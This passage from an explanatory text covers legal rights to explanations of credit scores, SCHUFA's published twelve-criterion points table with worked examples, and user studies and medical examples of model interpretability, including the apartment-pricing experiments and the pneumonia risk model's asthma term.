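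Nor can the company withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. It must hand any information it considers secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore examine a formula that CK never sees. The Court found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access whenever this would compromise a trade secret.

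The ruling covers the trained model as a company applied it to one person. It is less clear how much of the model the company has to explain. The English text of the judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, and a list of inputs might be enough for that. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", which would also require explaining the model's parts. The Court's answer does not mention the origin of the parameters.

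### A score that anyone can add up

About a year later, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, published its formula. The private company holds data on about 68 million people, and around 11,000 businesses can query it, as Jäger reports in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026). A poor score can cost someone a loan, a flat or a phone contract. The older score drew on 250 criteria, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2025), and the company kept the calculation secret. SCHUFA argued that people could manipulate a fully transparent score, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Schufa öffnet Blackbox*.

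The score that SCHUFA introduced on 17 March 2026 has only twelve criteria. Each criterion adds points, for a total between 100 and 999. The table shows the calculation for Jana, an invented 30-year-old who is paying off a car.

| Criterion | Possible points | Jana's record | Jana's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
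| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No credit card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | One year and 20 days | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
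| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | Two years | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | One instalment loan still open | 0 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **732** |

The points for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms come from Jäger's list, and the rest from SCHUFA's own explanations. Some of the rules are quite detailed. For example, Jana has been at her address for more than a year, but she still gets only 6 points because SCHUFA waits an extra 30 days before moving people up from the first-year band.

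Suppose Jana now takes out her first credit card. Without a card she had 24 points, because SCHUFA sees no credit risk in not having one, but she gets none for a card less than six months old. She also loses 35 points for the application, since SCHUFA awards 117 points for no inquiries in the past year and 82 for one. Her score falls by 59 points to 673. When the card is a year old, she will get 23 points for it, one fewer than she had without a card. Moving house had also lowered her score. If she still lived at an address where she had spent ten years, she would have 63 points for it instead of 6, and her score before she applied for the card would have been 789.

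These are counterfactual explanations of the kind the Court of Justice suggested, and Jana can work them out herself. Because the points are added together, a change in one criterion has the same effect whatever the rest of her record looks like, so the problem with the lender who rejects a combination of two things doesn't arise. The exception is an unsettled payment default. In that case SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the requesting company that the default exists.

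The score takes twelve look-ups and eleven additions to calculate, so it is simulatable by any reasonable standard, but only an experiment can show how well people do such calculations.

Outsiders can also use the table to check SCHUFA's claims about its score. The company states that it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in its current bank score to around 20%. The two inquiry criteria account for up to 216 of the 999 points, or 22%, so the statement holds. But inquiries weigh more than payment defaults if weight is measured by how much a criterion can change a score. Everyone who has a score receives at least 100 points for payment defaults, so this criterion can change a score by at most 164 points, whereas inquiries can change it by 216. Someone who has paid every bill but has applied for three bank accounts and triggered four inquiries by shops over the year loses more points than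 someone who has only just settled a default.

Most of the inputs are familiar, which makes the score largely decomposable. But a point has no unit, unlike the coefficient in the rent line, and the table doesn't show how much more likely a person with 789 points is to pay than a person with 732. The older scores came with percentages, which SCHUFA says it dropped for clarity.

Jana may also have calculated a different score from the one a bank uses. According to Jäger, only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were to use the new score at first and half by the end of 2026, and banks will not switch before 2028. UA.News, in *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), cites a *Der Spiegel* report that SCHUFA will keep separate scores for particular industries and clients until the end of 2028 at the latest. A bank could therefore reject Jana based on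 an older score that she cannot recalculate, even though her SCHUFA account shows 732. CK, with her very good score, was in much the same position.

### Whether age counts

Age is not among the twelve criteria of SCHUFA's new score, and Jäger reports SCHUFA's statement that age, origin, gender and name play no part in it. Some accounts differ, probably because of the older industry scores, which are still in use. SCHUFA says those may include the date of birth.

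Age still affects the new score indirectly, because four of the criteria measure how long something has existed. If a 22-year-old got a current account with an overdraft and a credit card at 18, SCHUFA gives 23 of 69 possible points for the age of the bank contract and at most 59 of 81 for the card. Even with full points on every other criterion, this person can't score above 931. Someone who opened a first account at 18 doesn't get full points for its age until 38.

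A limit of 931 is not severe, and SCHUFA told Jäger's readers that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the "good" or "excellent" class. But anyone who concludes from the list of criteria that age makes no difference has misunderstood the score. Explaining a model by naming its inputs has this weakness because an input that the designer leaves out may be closely related to others that remain.

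### Whether people wanted the sum or the reasons

In June 2026 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) published a collection of complaints from consumer advice centres, dated March to May that year, in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Advisers write such reports about especially striking cases, and vzbv points out that nobody can infer from them how common the problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The reports do give an idea of what kinds of explanation some people wanted.

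Some wanted to know how their score had come about. One day after the launch, a person in Saxony complained that consumers could not see which factors had changed their score or how to improve it. The points table shows how to improve a score but not why it changed, because comparing the old score with the new one requires both formulas, and SCHUFA has published only one. Someone in Hesse had their score upgraded under the old system, and a day later it dropped sharply under the new one. A person in Bavaria asked specific questions and received only a general explanation.

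Other people could have added up their points correctly and still been dissatisfied, because they objected to the criteria. One had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. The money did not help because none of the twelve criteria in the table covers savings or income, and this person complained that both should count. Another asked what their flat had to do with their finances, and a third asked why living on credit for longer should improve a score. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating ordinary features of being young as risks.

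A few complaints were about the recorded data rather than the calculation or the reasons. One person believed that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of residence, and reported that SCHUFA would correct it only if shown an official certificate, which costs money. SCHUFA did not say where it had got the date. The Court of Justice treats checking one's data as separate from explanation, because the right to check it comes from a different part of Article 15.

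The collection can't show which kind of complaint is more common, but the points table addresses only one of them. A person who disputes a criterion needs to know why it is included and why it is worth so many points.

According to vzbv, some people also felt that they had to avoid switching banks or providers to protect their score. This gives some support to SCHUFA's old argument for secrecy, even though these people were not trying to cheat. If many of them keep accounts they would otherwise have closed, the number of recent applications may predict less well who will pay. Publishing the points therefore has a drawback, although the complaints don't show how large it is. Under the old system, however, people could not notice that a criterion was unreasonable.

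### Where the points come from

SCHUFA gives a reason for most of its criteria, but some reasons explain more than others. It says that people with mortgages are less likely to default because banks check them thoroughly and usually lend only to those whose finances are stable. An open instalment loan, it says, leaves less money for other things. Both reasons describe a cause that readers can judge for themselves. For length of residence, SCHUFA says only that people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often. This is presumably true, but it does not explain why the two are related.

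None of these reasons explains the number of points, for example why someone who has stayed at the same address for 20 years gets 94 more points than someone who has just moved, rather than 50 or 150 more.

Designers of credit scores often derive such numbers from the odds that people will pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 out of 10,000 people who have just moved later default, compared with 100 out of 10,000 who have lived at the same address for 20 years. The odds of paying are then 9,600 to 400, or 24 to 1, in the first group and 9,900 to 100, or 99 to 1, in the second. The second odds are 99 / 24 = 4.125 times as high, which is slightly more than two doublings. If the designer decides that each doubling is worth 46 points, the difference between the groups is

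46 × log₂(4.125) ≈ 94 points.

But 94 points would mean odds only twice as high if the designer had made a doubling worth 94 points. A reader therefore cannot tell from the points alone how much the risk differs.

The calculation is also simplified because it covers one criterion in isolation. A designer would normally fit all the criteria together, so the points for each would depend on which others are in the score, as the price of a square metre did in the rent example. People who stay at one address for 20 years are probably older than average, and more of them may own their home or have a secure job. Since the score leaves out age and income, some of the 94 points may be a reward for age or income. Adding up the points can't show whether this is the case.

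SCHUFA does not say in its explanations of the criteria whether it used this method or another. It refers there to statistics on moves, mortgages and inquiries but gives no default rates. It also does not describe the sample of people the points are based on, the period over which it followed them, or how it chose the bands, such as the one that begins after seven months at an address.

To validate a score, its designer would apply it to people whose records were not used to set the points and compare the predictions with what these people later did. SCHUFA's general description of its new score calls it the first completely transparent one in the world but includes no results from such a test. The claim is fair for the whole formula and largely fair for its parts. It is unsupported for the learning algorithm, because outsiders cannot tell how the points were derived from the data or whether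 another sample would have produced similar ones.

In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to train models and calculate historical scores. SCHUFA had not told people about these records when they asked for their data. The company rejected the criticism, saying it needed the data to develop scoring methods scientifically. In October, after formal legal warnings and considerable public pressure, it announced that it would also give people information from the archive.

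SCHUFA's reply has some merit. Fitting or testing a score requires past records and knowledge of who later failed to pay, so a bureau that deleted everything promptly would find it hard to check its predictions. This is a reason to keep old data in some form, but not to leave them out when people ask what the company holds about them. Even the new access will do little to explain the points, because they depend on millions of records together and each person will see only their own.

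### When a person may demand an explanation of a score

Before December 2023, someone who was refused a loan could easily be sent back and forth between the bank and the credit bureau SCHUFA. The bank would say that the score came from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would say that the bank had made the decision. That month, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the bank's decision depends heavily on it, so the credit bureau must then give the customer an explanation.

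Customers still had to prove that the score had been so important, usually without knowing how the bank decides. Four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores took the matter to court. SCHUFA had sent them tables of scores, rating grades and probabilities of payment, and referred them to its website for more, as Berliner Zeitung describes in *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). In 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely sided with them and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the most important criteria.

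Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned these rulings on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) because the Dresden judges had not established whether the scores had decisively influenced any contract. The special right to an explanation exists only if a score had such an influence. But the court also made this influence much easier to prove. A customer only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive, although SCHUFA can try to rebut this, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) explains.

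SCHUFA welcomed the outcome, which Reuters called a partial success for the company in *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). It was partial because the Federal Court also found that the information from 2023 was not enough. If the Dresden court now finds that the four people have a right to an explanation, SCHUFA will have to tell them more. The Dresden court must also decide again how much more, according to mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026).

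Making the right depend on a refusal has some logic. The Court of Justice gave CK a right to an explanation so that she could contest a decision, and someone who has not been turned down has no decision to contest. But people often want to know how their score works before they apply for a mortgage, when they can still correct a mistake or put off getting a new credit card. The judgments do not help these people, who have only the general right to see their data.

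The judgments therefore concern who receives an explanation and contain little about what it must include. They do not change the requirement from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company explain how it applied its trained model to one person. Disclosing the weights, as the Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to do, would have gone further and revealed parts of the model. All four cases concern the older scores, however. SCHUFA has published the weights of its new score for everyone, including people with no legal claim to them.

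### Section 37a and the AI Act

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, fills part of this gap. Reuters reports that it requires SCHUFA to explain how it calculates scores, whether or not the score has had bad consequences. For the older scores, according to UA.News, the free copy of a person's data will now contain the scores that companies received in the past twelve months, the data behind them, the criteria with the most weight and an indicator of how good the forecasts are.

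These disclosures cover only some parts of the model. A person who knows the most important criteria but not the points for each can't repeat the calculation. The quality indicator measures how often the score is right, which a customer can't learn from even a clear formula, but it doesn't explain how the score works.

Section 37a also restricts the data that credit scores can use. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), scores may no longer use a person's age, gender or name, payments into and out of bank accounts, data from social networks, address data, or sensitive data such as health information. The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method.

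According to Mittelstand Cafe, the law does not expressly settle whether the length of time at an address counts as address data, so supervisory authorities and courts will have to interpret it. While the bill was still a draft, Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, asked for a much narrower ban that would have applied only to scores based on address data alone. If the courts decide that the ban covers length of residence, SCHUFA will have to drop a criterion worth up to 94 points. Deleting that row would lower the maximum score to 905, but it would probably not be enough. If SCHUFA fitted the criteria together, the other eleven would need new points as well.

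The requirement of demonstrable relevance addresses the origin of the score more directly than anything in the court rulings. A credit bureau must have statistical evidence, not just a plausible reason, for using each kind of data. But evidence that length of residence is relevant would not show why it is worth 94 points. A company could also prove relevance to a supervisory authority without showing the proof to the people it scores.

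Two articles of the EU's AI Act of 2024 overlap with these rules, since the Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Whether a fixed table of points counts as an AI system is debatable, but a more complex credit model could well count as one. Under the Act as adopted, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest.

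Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It could help someone whose loan officer considered a score along with other information, because the GDPR's rules cover only decisions that are fully automated or depend heavily on the score. The company that made the decision, such as the bank, must explain it, but the explanation need not include the model's parameters.

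Article 13 requires the developer of a system to ensure that the companies using it can interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, give relevant information about the data used for training and testing. SCHUFA's points table lacks this kind of information about the origin of a score, but Article 13 entitles the bank, not the applicant, to receive it.

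## An experiment on whether people can follow a small model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, to test how well people follow a small model and whether this helps them. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model much like the rent line.

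One version of the model used two input variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Its formula appears in the instructions to participants, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reproduced in an earlier version of the paper:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the model predicts 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so they saw $1.0 million for this apartment.

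The other version kept these three numbers and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so all participants saw the same predictions for the same apartments. They could also all see the same eight facts about each apartment. The only differences were whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients.

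### The task and the measurements

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and paid each a flat $2.50. They randomly assigned about 250 people to each of the four presentations and another 252 to a group with no model. In a practice round of ten apartments, participants learned the model's prediction and each apartment's sale price.

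For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The difference between the guess and the model's prediction is the *simulation error*. Someone who guessed $900,000 for the apartment above would have a simulation error of $100,000.

The difference between the model's prediction and a participant's estimate measures how closely that person followed the model. Following it closely made sense for the first ten apartments because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. The model greatly overpriced the last two apartments, which had odd layouts, so it was better to deviate from its predictions for those.

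The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. They predicted that people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model would be best at guessing its output, and would follow it more closely than others followed the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. For the odd apartments, they registered only a prediction that the groups would differ, although they expected visible coefficients to help.

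### Predicting the model's output and following its advice

The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments, which sold for about $1.2 million on average.

| Model shown | Participants | Simulation error | Distance from the model's advice | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
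| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

The prediction about simulation was right. With two inputs, showing the coefficients reduced the simulation error by about a third. But with eight inputs, people who saw the coefficients did worse than people who didn't. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high.

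Even $132,000 is a large error for people who had the formula in front of them. Anyone who did the sum correctly would have been within $50,000 every time, since rounding would be the only source of error. Many participants must have estimated instead of calculating, and the flat payment gave them no financial reason to do otherwise. Both versions are probably simulatable in Lipton's sense, but people who can work through a model don't always do so.

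The eight-input model also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, like the rent model that subtracted €100 per room. The researchers suspect that some participants found this confusing or thought it was a mistake.

People did not follow the small, visible model more closely. Their estimates differed from its predictions by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for the large, hidden model. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about $50,000 or more, but this small difference was also in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Based on the prices listed in the paper, participants would have been off by about $165,000 on average if they had copied the model's predictions. They adjusted the predictions instead and were off by well over $230,000, which was still much less than the error without a model.

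A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured the same thing differently. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model and could then revise their estimates. If someone starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000, their *weight of advice* is 0.5, because they moved half of the way to the prediction. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the small, visible model and the large, hidden one.

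### Noticing large mistakes

One of the odd apartments had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients made worse estimates for this apartment than people who didn't, and people with no model did better than both.

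The researchers invented the other apartment, a one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1,516,000. There is no true price to compare this with, but it is safe to assume it is too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prediction.

This difference disappeared in the third experiment, which led Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to suggest that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the strange layout, an effect they call information overload. Participants in the third experiment had already looked at every apartment before they saw the model, so they had a better chance of noticing the layout.

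Another possible cause is that participants in the first two experiments could still see their guess of the model's output when they gave their own estimate. Those who understood the model well had guessed a high number, which may have pulled their own estimate up. Those who couldn't see the coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation. It used only the two-input model and left out the guessing step, so that no earlier guess could influence the estimates. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. The experiment also included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

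| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, as shown | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Coefficients visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

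Without the message, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model by about $70,000, and those who didn't corrected it by about $180,000. With the message, the two groups gave the same average estimate for the larger apartment. A difference of $50,000 remained for the smaller one, but it was not statistically significant.

These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. The message directed people's attention to the layout and also told them to use it in their estimates. Some participants may have already noticed the three bathrooms, seen that the model added $350,000 for each, and accepted this as a reason for the high price. The message could have changed their minds too. A display with just two coefficients and a constant also seems unlikely to overload many people. The researchers did not interview participants or record how they reached their estimates, so they could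 not tell which explanation was right. The practical result is better supported, because three of the four experiments found that visible coefficients made people worse at correcting large mistakes.

### Why understanding the formula is not enough

A person needs only the formula to predict the model's output, but to know when to follow its advice, they also need to know how accurate it is compared with their own judgment. The coefficients don't show this, and everyone had seen the same ten results in the practice round. Seeing the formula can even give people reasons to disagree with good advice, such as the fact that the formula ignores the number of bedrooms.

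Noticing a mistake requires knowledge about apartments that isn't in the model. Someone who simulates the model perfectly gets the model's prediction of $1,516,000 for the apartment with three bathrooms, and must then realise that nobody would pay that much.

But visible coefficients can help people find mistakes if they look for them. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. However, they were examining the model, while participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

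### Other ways to measure whether people can follow a model

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) used a more varied set of 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Its survey put multiple-choice questions about them to 334 people, mostly reached through university departments and online forums. Each person answered four questions on simulatability and four on decomposability.

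One simulatability question asked for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it always has a value. These questions test something narrower than Lipton's decomposability, because a person can answer them correctly without knowing what x₁ or x₂ stands for.

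Virgolin and colleagues then combined both kinds of answer into one score, the share of correct answers multiplied by how confident people were. Their results therefore do not show whether the two abilities go together. They do suggest which formulas are hard to follow:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (length) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested directly inside each other)

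The length counts every variable, constant and operation. One more input to a linear model adds a variable, a coefficient, a multiplication and an addition, which together lower the score by 1.8 points. A single cosine lowers it by 4.1 points. The score therefore depends on the kind of operation as well as the model's size, although this equation explains only about half of the variation in scores.

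People can also predict a model without following its calculation. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying how it worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well if the ranking followed a single concept that they recognised and applied the same way the algorithm did, even when the algorithm was based on a large language model. If any of these conditions failed, their answers were close to random, even when the algorithm just counted certain words.

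This is a problem for using simulation error to measure simulatability, because a low error may mean that someone worked through the model or only that its predictions match their own judgment. Asking people to explain the rule in words doesn't fully solve this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that people who could state an AI system's rule also tended to predict its decisions well, but this relationship did not hold for individual participants. This may be because people can learn to use a pattern without being able to describe it.

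### Later studies and their limits

The researchers closely replicated their first experiment in a second one, and they have published their data and code. Most later studies have addressed different questions. For example, *(De)Noise* (2024) reused the apartment data to study how to make people's estimates more consistent with one another.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted the demand for bicycles. Those with a transparent model made somewhat smaller errors than those with an opaque one, but the difference was not significant. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports two studies of models that first identify familiar concepts in an image and then classify the image from those concepts. These models helped people more than opaque ones did, but only when the task seemed difficult,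 the concepts were easy to spot and people actively worked with the model. Transparency can therefore improve decisions, but the apartment experiments show that designers shouldn't assume it will.

Many studies are also much smaller. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people each had four attempts at predicting what a decision tree would do in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, whose answers to five warm-up questions were correct 83% of the time. Some researchers now use no human participants. *ConSim* (2025) has a language model guess another model's outputs, which makes large tests easier but doesn't show what a person would understand.

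The apartment experiments were large, but their participants were lay people who spent at most an hour on about a dozen apartments. An estate agent who used the same formula every day might soon learn that it overvalues bathrooms. Someone checking their own SCHUFA score has only one case, plenty of time and a strong reason to get the sum right, so they may do much better than the participants, who were paid a flat $2.50.

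The models were also tiny. The groups with hidden coefficients give some idea of how people treat advice from a model they can't read, since those participants couldn't know that it was a simple sum. But no participant studied the inside of a large model, so we can learn little from the results about whether experts could understand one with months of work and better tools.

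## A pneumonia risk model whose parts can be read one at a time

The researchers who ran the apartment experiments found their model's weaknesses by reading its formula before anyone else used it. Doctors can check a medical model the same way if they can read its parts. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example, a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

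The example goes back to a project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify low-risk pneumonia patients, whom doctors could then treat at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers considered them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead. A more readable method, which produced a list of rules, had learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The researchers could delete that rule. But they were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they couldn't check what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had received especially careful treatment, for example, a network might have classified them as low-risk patients who could be sent home.

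### How the model adds up a patient's risk

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a *generalized additive model*, which gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results. They also gave some pairs of inputs a joint term:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, in this case the probability of death. The constant β₀ is the baseline risk, fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs together, which can be shown as a heat map. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which the terms can be added, here the logarithm of the odds of dying. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs, the formula becomes logistic regression. SCHUFA's new credit score has much the same form, with a table of points instead of each curve.

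The learning algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees. It first fits the best model without pairs of inputs, then searches the remaining errors for pairs that would improve the predictions. In the pneumonia model it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 terms together with the 46 single inputs.

The curve for age shows how to read a term:

| Age | Contribution to the score |
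|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 82 | +0.20 |
| 86 | +0.35 |

Every term averages zero across the training patients, so a positive value means more risk than average. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.197, and all of a patient's terms other than age add up to zero. If the patient is 40, the score is −2.197 − 0.27 = −2.467, and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^2.467), or 7.8%. If the patient is 86, the score is −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, and the probability is 13.6%.

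The difference of 0.62 between these ages multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.9, whatever the patient's other values, as long as age isn't part of a pair. But at least two of the ten pairs include age. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, as expected, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Seeing the full effect of age therefore requires more than one graph.

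A reader can see the shape of a curve and still not know what caused it. The age curve has a small jump at 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. Another jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it could be an artefact of the model. Even an input with a familiar name may not mean what a reader expects. The heart rate curve looked so odd that the researchers went back to the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120.

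### Accuracy against less readable models

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days.

The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned) than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

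| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (adds up many small models) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences are small, but the additive models did not lose accuracy by being readable. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so they would be about level with the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. Logistic regression had received age and other measurements in ranges chosen by medical experts, and when the additive model received the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

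The pneumonia model is small enough to work through by hand with patience, but the readmission model has 4,456 terms. A doctor can still look up the terms that matter most for one patient. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top six terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four. The readmission model is therefore decomposable but far too large to simulate. Lipton equates decomposability with "intelligibility" as Lou, Caruana and a colleague described it in 2012.

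### The asthma term

Like the old rules, the new model learned that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Without that treatment, they would have been in much greater danger than other patients.

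The model was therefore right about what had happened to these patients, but using it to decide whom to admit to hospital would be dangerous, because patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept them alive. Lipton cites the case as an example of a model whose use changes the conditions under which its predictions were true.

In the additive model, doctors can find the problem by looking at one graph. They can then set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because the term averages zero, removing it barely changes the model's average prediction. Someone could also repair a neural network, for instance by retraining it without asthma as an input, but only after discovering the problem.

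The graph shows that something is wrong, but only people who knew how hospitals treated asthma could explain why. The data are also of little use for correcting the problem. If few asthma patients received ordinary care, the records can't show how high the corrected term should be, so the doctors have to estimate it. They also can't check their estimate by measuring the model's accuracy on the test patients. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a safer model may well appear slightly less accurate.

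Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. Correcting only the asthma term would leave both patterns in place, so a patient with asthma and chronic lung disease could still get a score that is too low.

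### When the same input raises and lowers risk

Anyone can see that the asthma term is suspicious. A plausible term can be just as misleading. Lipton's remark that vaccination may seem to raise or lower flu risk, depending on the other inputs, is easy to check with invented numbers:

| Group | Vaccinated people | Expected flu cases | Unvaccinated people | Expected flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
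| 100 old people | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 100 young people | 20 | 0.2 (1%) | 80 | 1.6 (2%) |
| All 200 people | 100 | 8.2 (8.2%) | 100 | 5.6 (5.6%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. But vaccinated people as a whole are more likely to get flu, because most of them are old. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Now fit two additive models to these people, using the logarithm of the risk as the scale:

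- With age: log(risk) = log(2%) + 2.30 if old − 0.69 if vaccinated
- Without age: log(risk) = log(5.6%) + 0.38 if vaccinated

The model with age fits all four groups exactly. For an old vaccinated person, it starts at 2%, multiplies by 10 for age and halves the result for the vaccine, which gives 10%. The model without age predicts as well as possible from vaccination status alone. But a reader who takes its +0.38 as the effect of the vaccine will conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

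The term has a clear meaning in both models, but that meaning depends on whether age is an input, which the graph doesn't show. With age in the model, the term compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age, and without age, it compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people. The price of a square metre in the rent example changed for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves would change if the model were retrained with inputs added or removed.

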